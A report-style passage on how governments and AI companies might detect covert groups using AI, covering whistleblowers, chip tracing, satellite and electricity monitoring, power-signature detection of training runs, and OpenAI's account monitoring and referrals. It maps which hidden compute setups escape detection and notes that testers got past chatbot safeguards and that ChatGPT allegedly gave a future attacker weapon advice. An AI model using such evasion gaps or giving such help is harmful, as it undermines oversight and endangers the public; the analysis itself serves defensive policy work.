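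Governments could also look for human sources more systematically. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban large training runs and some AI research. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. Countries would check compliance partly through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes. The draft would also protect whistleblowers and allow challenge inspections to give further assurance against secret projects. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

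They argue that interviews are practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already judged that interviews and whistleblower programmes were likely to be effective and had strong precedents. Both works mainly concern secret state projects, which would need many specialists. If 20,000 people have the necessary skills and inspectors interview 1,000 of them at random, the inspectors have a 92% chance of speaking to someone from a hidden project with 50 specialists, but only a 10% chance if the project has two. That person might also lie. A group that downloads a finished model may need none of these specialists, in which case the interviews would miss it.

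*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, makes a broader case for human sources. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, gives three reasons why AI will make them more valuable. First, AI will make technical spying cheap for everyone, so technical spying will give any one country less of an advantage. Second, AI will fill communications with convincing fakes. If a government generated ten fake phone calls for every real one, a source inside that government could help identify the real ones. Third, AI may make electronic messages harder to trust or easier to decrypt, so spies and their sources will have more reason to meet in person.

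Mulligan writes about rival states, and his argument only partly applies to covert groups. The first reason matters little here, since police investigating a sect aren't competing with it to collect better satellite images. The second is more relevant because anyone with a capable model can produce fakes.

Mulligan also concedes that intelligence from human sources becomes less valuable overall as fewer people have access to the information, which is what happens when AI agents replace recruits. A source inside a four-person group would be extremely valuable, but only four people could become that source. His argument is a good reason to try harder to find human sources, though they remain just as hard to find.

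AI will probably also increase the number of false informers. Mulligan writes that few people could once invent a convincing series of secrets, and most couldn't forge photographs and documents to support them. Generative AI makes both easier. Even before AI, he writes, most people who walked in to offer secrets were lying, disturbed or otherwise unhelpful.

AI might help to screen these people, and Mulligan cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory. But suppose that 1,000 people come forward, 20 telling the truth and 980 lying. The system would accept about 20 honest people and about 20 liars, so only about half of the people it accepted would be telling the truth. Mulligan expects it to be less accurate outside the laboratory. It would also accept someone who sincerely believed a false story. A detail that investigators can check, such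 as the address where a group keeps its equipment, is much better evidence than whether someone seems honest.

### Following the money

A group that tells nobody its plans still has to pay for things. Banks in most countries must check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions to the authorities. Investigators can also find a group while looking into someone else's finances, as Italian magistrates did with the P2 lodge.

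Money laundering rules are designed mainly to catch people who hide the criminal origin of their money. A covert group's money may be entirely legal, since it can come from savings, donations or a real business. The group's purchases may therefore reveal more than its sources of money. A bank might notice several customers giving everything they own to the same organisation, as Aum's members did, but some lawful religious orders ask the same of their members.

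*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a short forum post, applies the idea of anti-money-laundering (AML) work to AI by proposing to combine public records to find hidden training runs. It doesn't suggest changing banking rules. The records would cover shell companies, chip purchases, imports, building permits, job advertisements, and electricity and water use. Each would reveal little by itself, but together they might connect a new company with a shipment of servers and a request for more power. The writer says that acquaintances from Ukraine built a tool for searching the government's procurement website, with the aim of estimating how much compute the country has. The writer calls the proposal "very raw", and it would probably need a lot of staff and money.

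Such a system would find a large training site more easily than the two servers a small group needs to run a downloaded model. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100 chips, enough to fill both servers, at about $500,000 in 2025. Many businesses could spend that much without attracting attention. The MIRI draft would let governments use chip distributors' sales records and other financial information, which could reveal the purchase even if the buyer's bank saw nothing unusual.

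Agents also change what a group spends its money on. Twenty recruits need wages, or at least food and rent, so a group that employs them makes many small payments, and some of its members may have income they can't explain. A group that uses agents makes fewer payments to people and more to chip sellers or cloud companies. This gives investigators fewer people to question, but the companies probably keep better records than the recruits would have. Those records are most useful when a purchase doesn't fit the buyer. For example, half a million dollars' worth of AI servers would be a normal purchase for an engineering firm, but investigators would have reason to ask why a meditation centre with thirty members needed them.

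## Finding hidden chips and computing sites

Chips are the only part of an AI project with much of a physical presence, so most proposals for finding secret AI work start with them. Even two AI servers in a meditation centre would need power, cooling and a room. Investigators can check the records of companies that sell or rent out chips, then satellite images and electricity data, and finally visit the premises. These methods differ greatly in the size of site they can find. All of them work much better against a group that trains a large model than against one that uses a model somebody else has trained.

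### How large a hidden site would be

The draft treaty written for MIRI would require owners to register any cluster of chips above a certain size. The limits are 16 H100-equivalents of processing power and 1,280 gigabytes of memory, about what two ordinary eight-chip servers contain. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second. Two such servers are enough to run Ergo, one of the larger downloaded models, so a group could run it without registering anything even if the treaty came into force.

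Training a model takes far more computing power than running one. It is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic steps, or FLOP (floating-point operations). A US executive order temporarily required companies to report any model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that about 2,000 H100 chips could finish a run of that size in two years, while a run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 20,000.

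Developers normally put all the chips used to train a model in one building because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Distributed training divides them among separate sites. In a method called DiLoCo, each site keeps a complete copy of the model and trains it for many steps before exchanging its changes with the others. A well-funded group might therefore use many small sites, none of which would look like a data centre.

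MIRI's memory limit makes this harder. Each site has to hold the whole model, so a group that kept to 1,280 gigabytes would have to train a smaller model for longer to get the same performance. Parshall estimates that the limit raises the number of 16-chip sites needed from about 130 to about 300 for a 10^26 run, and from about 1,300 to almost 34,000 for a 10^27 run.

### Chip sales and resale

Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so investigators can start with their customer records. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, relies on this in its proposal, Plan A. The United States and China would trace existing chips, move them to licensed data centres and let each other's auditors in. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the plan, reports that the project expects to locate about 98.5%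 of the chips.

The project also estimates, with 80% confidence, that if China began secretly and competently diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute before the United States had unambiguous evidence. This assumes that the United States also carries out the plan's controls competently.

Existing US export controls seem to do worse than that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That is about 3% of the world's AI compute, or twice the top of the Plan A range. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI started from nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press reports, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The most important input is a guess that about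 25% of diversion is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, though Epoch AI considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

The largest known cases came to light because a company had bought more hardware than its sites held or had room for. US prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips through a company that had no room to store or use so many servers. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes a complex set of ultimate owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China, so investigators may learn little from the name on an invoice about who controls the chips.

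C4ADS also traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total, which it considers an undercount. They averaged about $270,000 each, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. So investigators can sometimes trace purchases as small as a covert group would make, at least after the fact and if trade records name the chips. CNAS (2025) describes methods that defeat this kind of tracing, including chains of distributors, shell companies and false labels on shipments.

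A group in the United States or Europe wouldn't need to smuggle servers, because export controls don't stop it from buying them at home. The seller would have an accurate record of the sale, but it would be one of many similar records of sales to ordinary businesses. If the buyer later resold the servers, the record would show the wrong owner. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US export-control bureau keep tracking chip sales and that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI compute. The first measure would help mainly with new chips, while the second might also find chips that have changed owners.

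The AI Futures Project's estimate is best read as an upper bound for a covert group, because such a group would get far fewer chips than a state. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so even 0.1% would have been 22,000. At the MIRI draft's price of $500,000 for sixteen, those chips would cost almost $700 million. A government can pay that from its budget and tell its customs officers and police not to interfere. It may also have its own chip factories. China has a further advantage because selling export-controlled chips is legal there and buyers can use a fairly open market, according to Epoch AI. A private group has to hide from the authorities where it lives, and any of its suppliers might report it.

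### Checks on cloud customers

A group can avoid buying and housing chips by renting them from a cloud company. The provider knows the name on the account, how the customer pays and how many chips the account uses. But the customer chooses what to run on the chips, so the provider may know much less about the work than a chatbot company knows about its users' requests.

According to Epoch AI, US export controls as of April 2026 generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips in data centres outside China, subject to restrictions on how they used the chips and a check against sanctions lists. These lists contain people and organisations that a government already has reason to restrict, so the check could stop a known terrorist organisation but not a new sect that no government has heard of.

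A provider can learn more by checking whether the order fits the customer, much as investigators did with Supermicro's buyer. A customer who wants 2,000 chips for several months should be able to explain what business needs them. An order for 16 chips is too ordinary to justify many questions, so customer checks are much more likely to catch a large training run than a group running one model.

Providers can also look at how customers use the machines. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that cloud companies already offer tools to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, and that similar software might identify forbidden AI experiments from power use and memory traffic. Scher, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, suggests sting operations to catch chip owners willing to rent to an illegal project. Stings would be useful because all the other checks depend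 on an honest provider.

### Satellite images

Large modern AI data centres are hard to hide from above because they need so much cooling that some of the equipment stands on the roof or around the building. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI maps them from satellite images, building permits and other public documents. The researchers count the cooling fans and measure their diameter to estimate the site's power use, then use that to estimate its computing capacity. Epoch AI's map listed Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at 691 megawatts. Estimates based on cooling can be too high or too low by a factor of two.

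In November 2025 the map covered about 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide. The researchers usually need a news story, a rumour or an existing database to tell them where to look, and they warn that many sites below 100 megawatts may have none of these. Parshall says satellites can readily detect sites as small as about 10 megawatts. Both figures may be right, because an analyst who already suspects a building can probably recognise a 10-megawatt data centre, while one searching a whole country may overlook a 100-megawatt site.

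Ten megawatts can power and cool about 6,000 H100s. A single site able to finish a 10^27 run in two years would use about 32 megawatts and cover more than 5,000 square metres, so satellites should find it. They could not find a pair of servers, which use about 1/400 of the power of the smallest site Parshall thinks satellites can detect.

Satellite images also don't show who is using a site. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, because companies sometimes keep their rental agreements secret. A faction inside an AI company could do all its work in a data centre whose location is publicly known.

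### Electricity use

Electricity data can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall, of the Canary Institute, examined whether US utilities could find one with only 16 H100s. A server with eight of these chips is rated at 10.2 kilowatts but usually runs at about 80% of that, or roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, so 16 chips draw about 16 kilowatts. Cooling adds between 30% and 110%. Parshall assumes 60%, which brings the total to about 26 kilowatts. A typical American household averages 1.2 kilowatts, so the site uses about the same amount of electricity as 20 households. Newer chips would need about 18 kilowatts for the same processing power, which is about what 15 households use.

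Parshall rules out homes because the site would need at least half the capacity of the transformer that typically serves a group of houses, and possibly more than all of it. The house would also probably need a second air-conditioning unit that ran all year.

That leaves commercial and industrial premises, where 26 kilowatts stands out less. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. To narrow these down, Parshall uses the load factor, which is average power use divided by peak use. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5. A training site uses a fairly steady amount of power day and night, so its load factor is close to 1.

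Very few ordinary buildings look like that, but estimates of how few differ widely. Among 796 buildings with meter data and an average load above 50 kilowatts, six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a computer model of the national building stock, only about seven or eight of 492,000 did. If the measured share held nationally, inspectors would have about 3,700 innocent buildings to check instead of eight, which would still be feasible. But the measured buildings were mostly on campuses and hardly any were industrial, so the true number could be higher.

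Utilities have found smaller loads than the 16-chip site's while looking for cannabis farms, which need strong lighting. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers with unusually high electricity use. According to court filings that Parshall cites, the threshold for being listed fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. The lower figure averages 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what the 16-chip site would use. The lists led to a lawsuit, and any search of this kind raises privacy objections.

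In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. BC Hydro, the provincial utility, installed smart meters and looked for unusual patterns in their data. It later measured how much electricity entered each part of the network and subtracted what customers' meters recorded. If the difference was too large, it sent crews to investigate. Theft fell by more than 80%. Parshall estimates from police records that a typical farm used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about the same as the 16-chip site, and that there were about 4,000 farms at the peak.

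This is a good precedent for finding loads of the right size, but comparing supply with meter readings finds only electricity that nobody has paid for, and a secret AI group may pay its bills. The network measurements also came late, when theft had already been falling for about two years, so most of the early improvement came from the smart meters. BC Hydro had a strong reason to search because it was losing about $100 million a year. It loses nothing from a server room whose operator pays for the electricity, so a regulator would probably have to order the search.

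Human observation also matters more than these cases might suggest. Five British electricity suppliers counted their leads on theft in 2013 and found that only 8% came from data analysis, while 26% came from meter readers and 24% came from tip-offs, the police and other sources combined.

Parshall also considered whether a utility could spot a site by monitoring the lines that leave local substations, without examining each customer's meter. When a site switches on at night, the 26-kilowatt jump can be seven or eight times as large as ordinary fluctuations, but during the day other equipment often causes larger jumps. The United States has about 200,000 of these lines, so a detector that raised one false alarm a day on each would produce about six million a month. Reducing that to one a month nationwide would require a false-alarm rate six million times lower, which nobody has shown how to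 achieve.

### Inspection

Meter data can't identify every site, because a small site may share a meter with a much larger business. Parshall counts about 235,000 premises in the United States whose other electricity use could hide a 16-chip site, and asks how many of them inspectors would need to visit at random.

Suppose N premises contain S hidden sites, and inspectors visit k of the premises. Each hidden site then has a k/N chance of a visit. If a visit to the right place succeeds with probability d, the chance that every site escapes is about (1 − dk/N)^S. Inspectors who want a probability g of finding at least one site therefore need this many visits:

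k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] / d

For a 10^26 training run, the number of sites (S) is about 130. Suppose every visit to one of these sites detects it (d = 1), and inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one (g = 0.95). The chance of missing all 130 is then 0.05, and the 130th root of 0.05 is about 0.977, so inspectors have to visit 2.3% of the premises. That is about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year over two years. By comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. So few visits are enough because inspectors need to find only one of the 130 sites.

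The number of visits depends heavily on how many sites the group has. The first row of this table applies the formula to a single site, and the others give Parshall's results.

| 16-chip sites | Largest training run in two years | Random inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 10^24 FLOP | About 112,000 |
| 13 | 10^25 FLOP | About 24,000 |
| 131 | 10^26 FLOP | About 2,600 |
| 1,313 | 10^27 FLOP | About 270 |

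More ambitious projects are therefore much easier to find. Inspectors would have to visit 95% of all candidate premises to have a 95% chance of finding a group with only one site, and no government is likely to attempt that.

The two-year period comes from an estimate of the longest training run worth starting. If a run takes too long, someone who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake it. Parshall assumes that a treaty has already slowed progress; at today's pace, the limit would be about four and a half months. A group would then need more than five times as many sites to finish in time, which would make the group easier to find. By the same formula, inspectors would need about 1,000 visits in those months, so the yearly rate would hardly change.

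Parshall's result depends more on other assumptions. It covers only sites connected to the grid, not those that generate their own power. It also assumes that the utility's measurements are trustworthy, which is reasonable for a government searching at home but less so for one checking a rival. Finally, it assumes that inspectors know what size of site they are looking for. If they had to cover every size, a 10^26 run would require about 6,700 visits a year instead of 2,600.

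The calculation also assumes that electricity data have already exposed every site outside the 235,000 premises. In Parshall's test, a crude screen of monthly electricity use missed 17% to 26% of the sites it should have caught. Allowing for these misses multiplies the number of inspections needed by 1.9. If inspectors also failed to detect the project on half their visits to the right place, they would need about 10,000 visits a year for a 10^26 run. That is only a third of OSHA's total, so the method looks fairly robust against a project of this size.

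False alarms would add to the work. The same crude screen flagged 17 of 804 meters with no hidden site behind them. At that rate, it would flag about 20,000 of the 943,000 commercial buildings that average more than 25 kilowatts. A stricter version flagged only four of the 17 but missed about half the sites the first version caught. Better methods may have lower error rates, but Parshall hasn't yet measured them.

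A project with 130 sites would also have to trust many people. At the MIRI draft's price, the servers would cost about $65 million, which a sect as rich as Aum Shinrikyo could have afforded. Finding 130 hosts would be harder. If one person at each site knew enough to expose the project, and each carried the 1% annual risk of exposure calculated for Aum, the chance of discovery over two years would be about 93%. That estimate may be too high, since some hosts might never learn what the machines were for. But Parshall expects each site to need a technician about once a year, and electricians or internet engineers might also notice an unusual installation.

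### What a known site is doing

After investigators locate a data centre, they still have to find out what its operator uses it for. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether investigators could distinguish training from inference using a power meter outside the operator's control. During training, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, and power use rises and falls with this rhythm. Inference for many users is less regular because requests arrive at different times. The researchers used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research to follow the rhythm of training even when it drifts.

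In five-minute recordings, Kimpson and colleagues' method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide. It raised a false alarm in 1% of recordings without a large training run. Since a day contains 288 five-minute periods, a data centre with no large training run would cause about three false alarms a day if each recording counted separately. The researchers therefore combined the recordings. In the hardest cases they tried, in which the operator was hiding the run, the method caught at least 87% within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for each data centre. In a small training experiment, this concealment nearly doubled the computing needed, or increased it even more.

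Kimpson and colleagues simulated all their power recordings, because operators keep measurements of whole data centres private. They had to design the inference part of the simulation themselves and haven't checked it against real data. Some lawful work, including large batches of inference, also has a regular rhythm and could set off the detector. The researchers have made a good case for testing the method in a real data centre. Until someone does, an alarm should lead to questions but wouldn't be enough on its own to justify an accusation.

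A month later, the same researchers found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) that measuring power use alone reveals little about how much computing has taken place. The energy needed for one operation varies with the type of arithmetic and the data, so the same amount of electricity can correspond to very different amounts of computing.

Based on their measurements of A100s, an older Nvidia chip, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 1 because some hidden calculations may run faster than the declared ones. This is a theoretical limit, but in an experiment the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity. With all the additional checks they considered, the theoretical limit fell to 0.059. One of those checks requires inspectors to know the chips' clock speed,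 and no method for that is ready to use. Another assumes they know what kind of work the operator might be hiding. A power meter therefore seems more useful for recognising training than for measuring how much undeclared work a site has done.

### What else governments could check

Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Most of them concern organisations or chips that the authorities already know about. The last column of the table is an inference about how useful these methods would be against a private group that nobody has identified.

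| Target | Number | Examples | Use against an unknown group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations | Substantial, if someone talks or makes a mistake |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI review of code, checks on chip design and manufacture | Little, except against a faction inside one |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training data, monitoring of inference, limits on which models may run | Only if the group uses monitored chips |
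| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Security for weights, limits on models able to do AI research | Makes the group less capable but doesn't find it |

Several of these measures have precedents. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and an AI treaty could place auditors in leading AI companies in the same way. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. No member has ever demanded one, so a legal right to inspect may achieve little if governments are reluctant to use it.

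Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. These are informal judgments, but they fit the evidence from electricity theft and past secret groups, where many leads came from people. Intelligence agencies could also read public research and watch for events or publications by people who ignore the ban for ideological reasons, though this would help only with groups that want an audience.

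Scher calls clusters of fewer than eight H100-equivalents effectively undetectable, because no known method could reliably find them all. About half of the new methods in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing than that to develop. A small group could therefore do some useful AI research in secret, but it would have more trouble confirming that its ideas worked in large models, since many promising methods fail at a larger scale and testing them there requires more chips.

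### Groups that don't need to train a model

A covert group that only wants to plan a cyberattack or write propaganda can run a downloaded model on two servers. A smaller model such as Llama 3.1 8B would fit on one chip, which, with cooling, uses slightly more power than an average household.

If the group ran agents on the two servers day and night, their electricity use could look as steady as a training site's, and Parshall's load-factor test might still flag them if they had their own meter. An inspector would then find ordinary equipment running software that anyone may download. About 116,000 commercial buildings in the United States report having a data-centre room. If dangerous groups used ten of those rooms, a search of all of them would turn up more than 11,000 harmless rooms for each dangerous one. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to know what people were asking the models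 to do, which is far more intrusive than reading a meter.

Kimpson and colleagues' detector would not help find a small secret group that only runs inference, because it treats inference as legitimate use. Random inspections would hardly ever reach the group's only site, so the best chance of finding the group through its hardware is probably to notice a purchase that doesn't fit the buyer.

Even groups that train models may become harder to find. Astral Codex Ten warns that AI that needs a city-sized data centre today may later need only the hardware of a university department. Once that much hardware can train a dangerous model, anyone might hide a few scattered supercomputers, and the United States and China could no longer rely on finding nearly all the chips that matter.

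A search for hidden chips will not find a group that rents access to a finished model. The AI company runs the model in its own data centre, on machines that also serve other customers, and the group's requests add almost nothing to the power use.

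## Spotting a group among the users of AI services

When a covert group rents a model, the company that runs it has much better evidence than a power meter provides. The company has the group's account and payment details, and usually a record of what the members typed and what the model answered. But hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and its maker, OpenAI, could never hire enough staff to read everything they write.

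### From an automated flag to a police report

Screening usually starts with classifiers, programs that score conversations for signs of a particular kind of misuse, such as planning violence or breaking into computers. Classifiers can check far more text than people can, but they rely mainly on wording, and a crime novelist may use the same words as someone planning a murder. The company chooses the score at which a conversation goes to a human reviewer. Screening is still needed even though models refuse some requests, since the GAO's testers got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tried.

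A company can also look for patterns without having staff read individual conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details, and software then groups similar summaries. This might show staff that several hundred accounts are all writing fake reviews of the same hotel. To protect privacy, the company can hide any cluster that comes from only a few people, but this makes the method better at finding mass spam than small conspiracies. If the minimum were 50 accounts, a covert group of four would never show up.

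When one account looks suspicious, investigators search for others connected with it, for example through payment details or identical text, and try to work out the purpose of the whole group. OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes this as focusing on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges with a model. In one case from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), a set of accounts wrote social media content for invented American and Chinese-immigrant identities and also asked for code to automate logins on several platforms. A marketing agency might want such code too, but it would have less reason to invent immigrant identities.

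One careless user can reveal a much larger operation. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. From those reports, OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

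After an investigation, the company can ban the accounts, warn other companies and inform the authorities. Warning other companies is important because such activity is seldom limited to one platform, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) points out. An AI company may have the drafts of a propaganda campaign, while a social network has the posts and the readers' reactions.

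The published counts are small. OpenAI's June report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covered ten cases, including a probable job scam from Cambodia and comment spam apparently from the Philippines. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026, an average of one a month, and nobody knows how many others it missed.

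### Two propaganda campaigns caught in 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned, one from Russia and one from Iran.

The Russian operators wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They worked partly through a front called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The operators seem to have run it through an invented woman named Mia Clark.

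The centre's staff were real people who interviewed experts and wrote most of its original material, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians. OpenAI called the centre the most complex front it had disrupted, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that in August the company had also banned other Russian accounts for promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

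The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors about their work. Those reports described the front and several of its fakes, so OpenAI's investigators could learn the purpose from them instead of guessing it from scattered requests. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that the operators were using AI to do less work, "but in this case it helped get them caught". The operators also wrote mostly in Russian. OpenAI doesn't offer its service in Russia, and they disguised their location, but the company concluded that they were probably there. It found signs of a link to an organisation that reportedly took over the influence work of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary group.

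By then the campaign had had some effect. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who said they supported Bandera from entering the country. Other fakes spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI rated the operation's reach 5 on a scale from 1 to 6, the highest rating it had yet given. It also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

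The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, the first from July 2025 and the last from October 2026. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators' social media comments drew very little attention. Some of the evidence came from other platforms, such as Instagram, whose public data placed the account of one supposedly American freelancer among the seven in Iran. OpenAI thought the work looked like that of a firm for hire but couldn't identify the firm.

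It is hard to say how much harm either campaign did. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) leaves open whether such campaigns change public opinion at all. Still, the Iranian operators had been placing articles for about fifteen months when OpenAI announced the bans. That delay may be tolerable with propaganda, but a group preparing a single attack might need less time.

These cases are also unreliable evidence of how well monitoring would find a covert group. The Russian operators exposed themselves by reporting to their superiors. Large organisations commonly require such reports, and terrorist leaders do something similar when they demand expense claims, but four people who meet every day have no reason to write them. Propaganda also has to appear in public, where journalists and other companies can examine it, whereas preparations for an attack do not. The front centre's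 staff could not have warned anyone, because they didn't know there was anything to report.

### The account OpenAI closed before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

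O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained how the company had handled the user's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to inform the police. The company banned the user for breaking the rules but didn't inform the police because it hadn't identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

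OpenAI's employees may have disagreed more than this suggests. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) reports that the system flagged the attacker's conversations several times and that employees debated whether to go to the police. Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to do so, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). If the criteria were too strict, OpenAI can loosen them, but if managers overruled the reviewers, looser criteria won't help much unless someone else makes the decision.

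The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT, because the attacker had a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it learned of this account only after the attacker's name became public. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarises a November media report alleging that ChatGPT gave the attacker advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the shooting. Any of those conversations that took place after the ban were presumably on the second account.

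OpenAI has since changed its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company considers a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

She described some of the changes as several months old, but OpenAI did not tell Global News exactly when it made them. If the new criteria were in force before February 10, OpenAI could have applied them to the old case in time. Rechecking past bans whenever the criteria change would be an easy precaution. Solomon said OpenAI had agreed to do this, but a spokesperson did not confirm it to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

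British Columbia announced in September that it was suing OpenAI in California for failing to notify the police (*Attorney General's statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI*, Rossland Telegraph, 2026). The province also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies more accountable. Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting, because that depends on what they would have found and done. But OpenAI lost track of the user when it closed the account, and because it didn't call the police, nobody else started looking.

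### Where to set the threshold

If a company waits for a user to name a target and a date, it will miss people who never mention them. But reporting everyone who talks about killing will send the police to novelists, angry teenagers and people in distress, some of whom may then stop asking for help. The table compares four possible rules. Its entries are inferences, except for OpenAI's own statements about what it did about the Tumbler Ridge account and what it would do now.

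| The company reports a user who | Tumbler Ridge account | Group planning years ahead | Innocent people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows credible and imminent planning | Missed | Probably missed until late | Few |
| Seems an imminent risk, even with no stated target, method or time | Caught | Probably missed until late | More, including people in distress |
| Seems to be working towards mass killing, however far off | Uncertain | Caught if its requests reveal the aim | Some researchers and writers |
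| Talks about violence at length | Caught | Caught only if members do so | Very many |

The requirement that a threat be imminent suits a lone gunman better than a patient group. Aum Shinrikyo first tried to spread a deadly toxin five years before it attacked the Tokyo subway, and for most of that time no reviewer could have called its next attack imminent. A group that hopes to release a pathogen in two years could kill far more people than a gunman, and early notice would be more useful because the police would have time to investigate. It therefore makes sense to drop the requirement for weapons that could kill very many people, and perhaps to send those cases to a specialist unit rather than a local police station.

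OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). This is the one figure it has released that bears on its current threshold for referral. It amounts to a little over two referrals a day, or at most about one for every million users. If police spent ten hours on each, they would need about 2,000 hours a quarter, the work of four full-time officers.

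Police time alone is therefore a weak reason to keep the referral threshold where it is. Ten times as many referrals would occupy only about 40 officers across many countries. A hundred times as many would occupy 400, which governments could afford, but would also bring some 80,000 people a year to the attention of the police. Dangerous users are so rare that nearly all of those people would probably be harmless, and the harm to them is a better reason not to lower the threshold.

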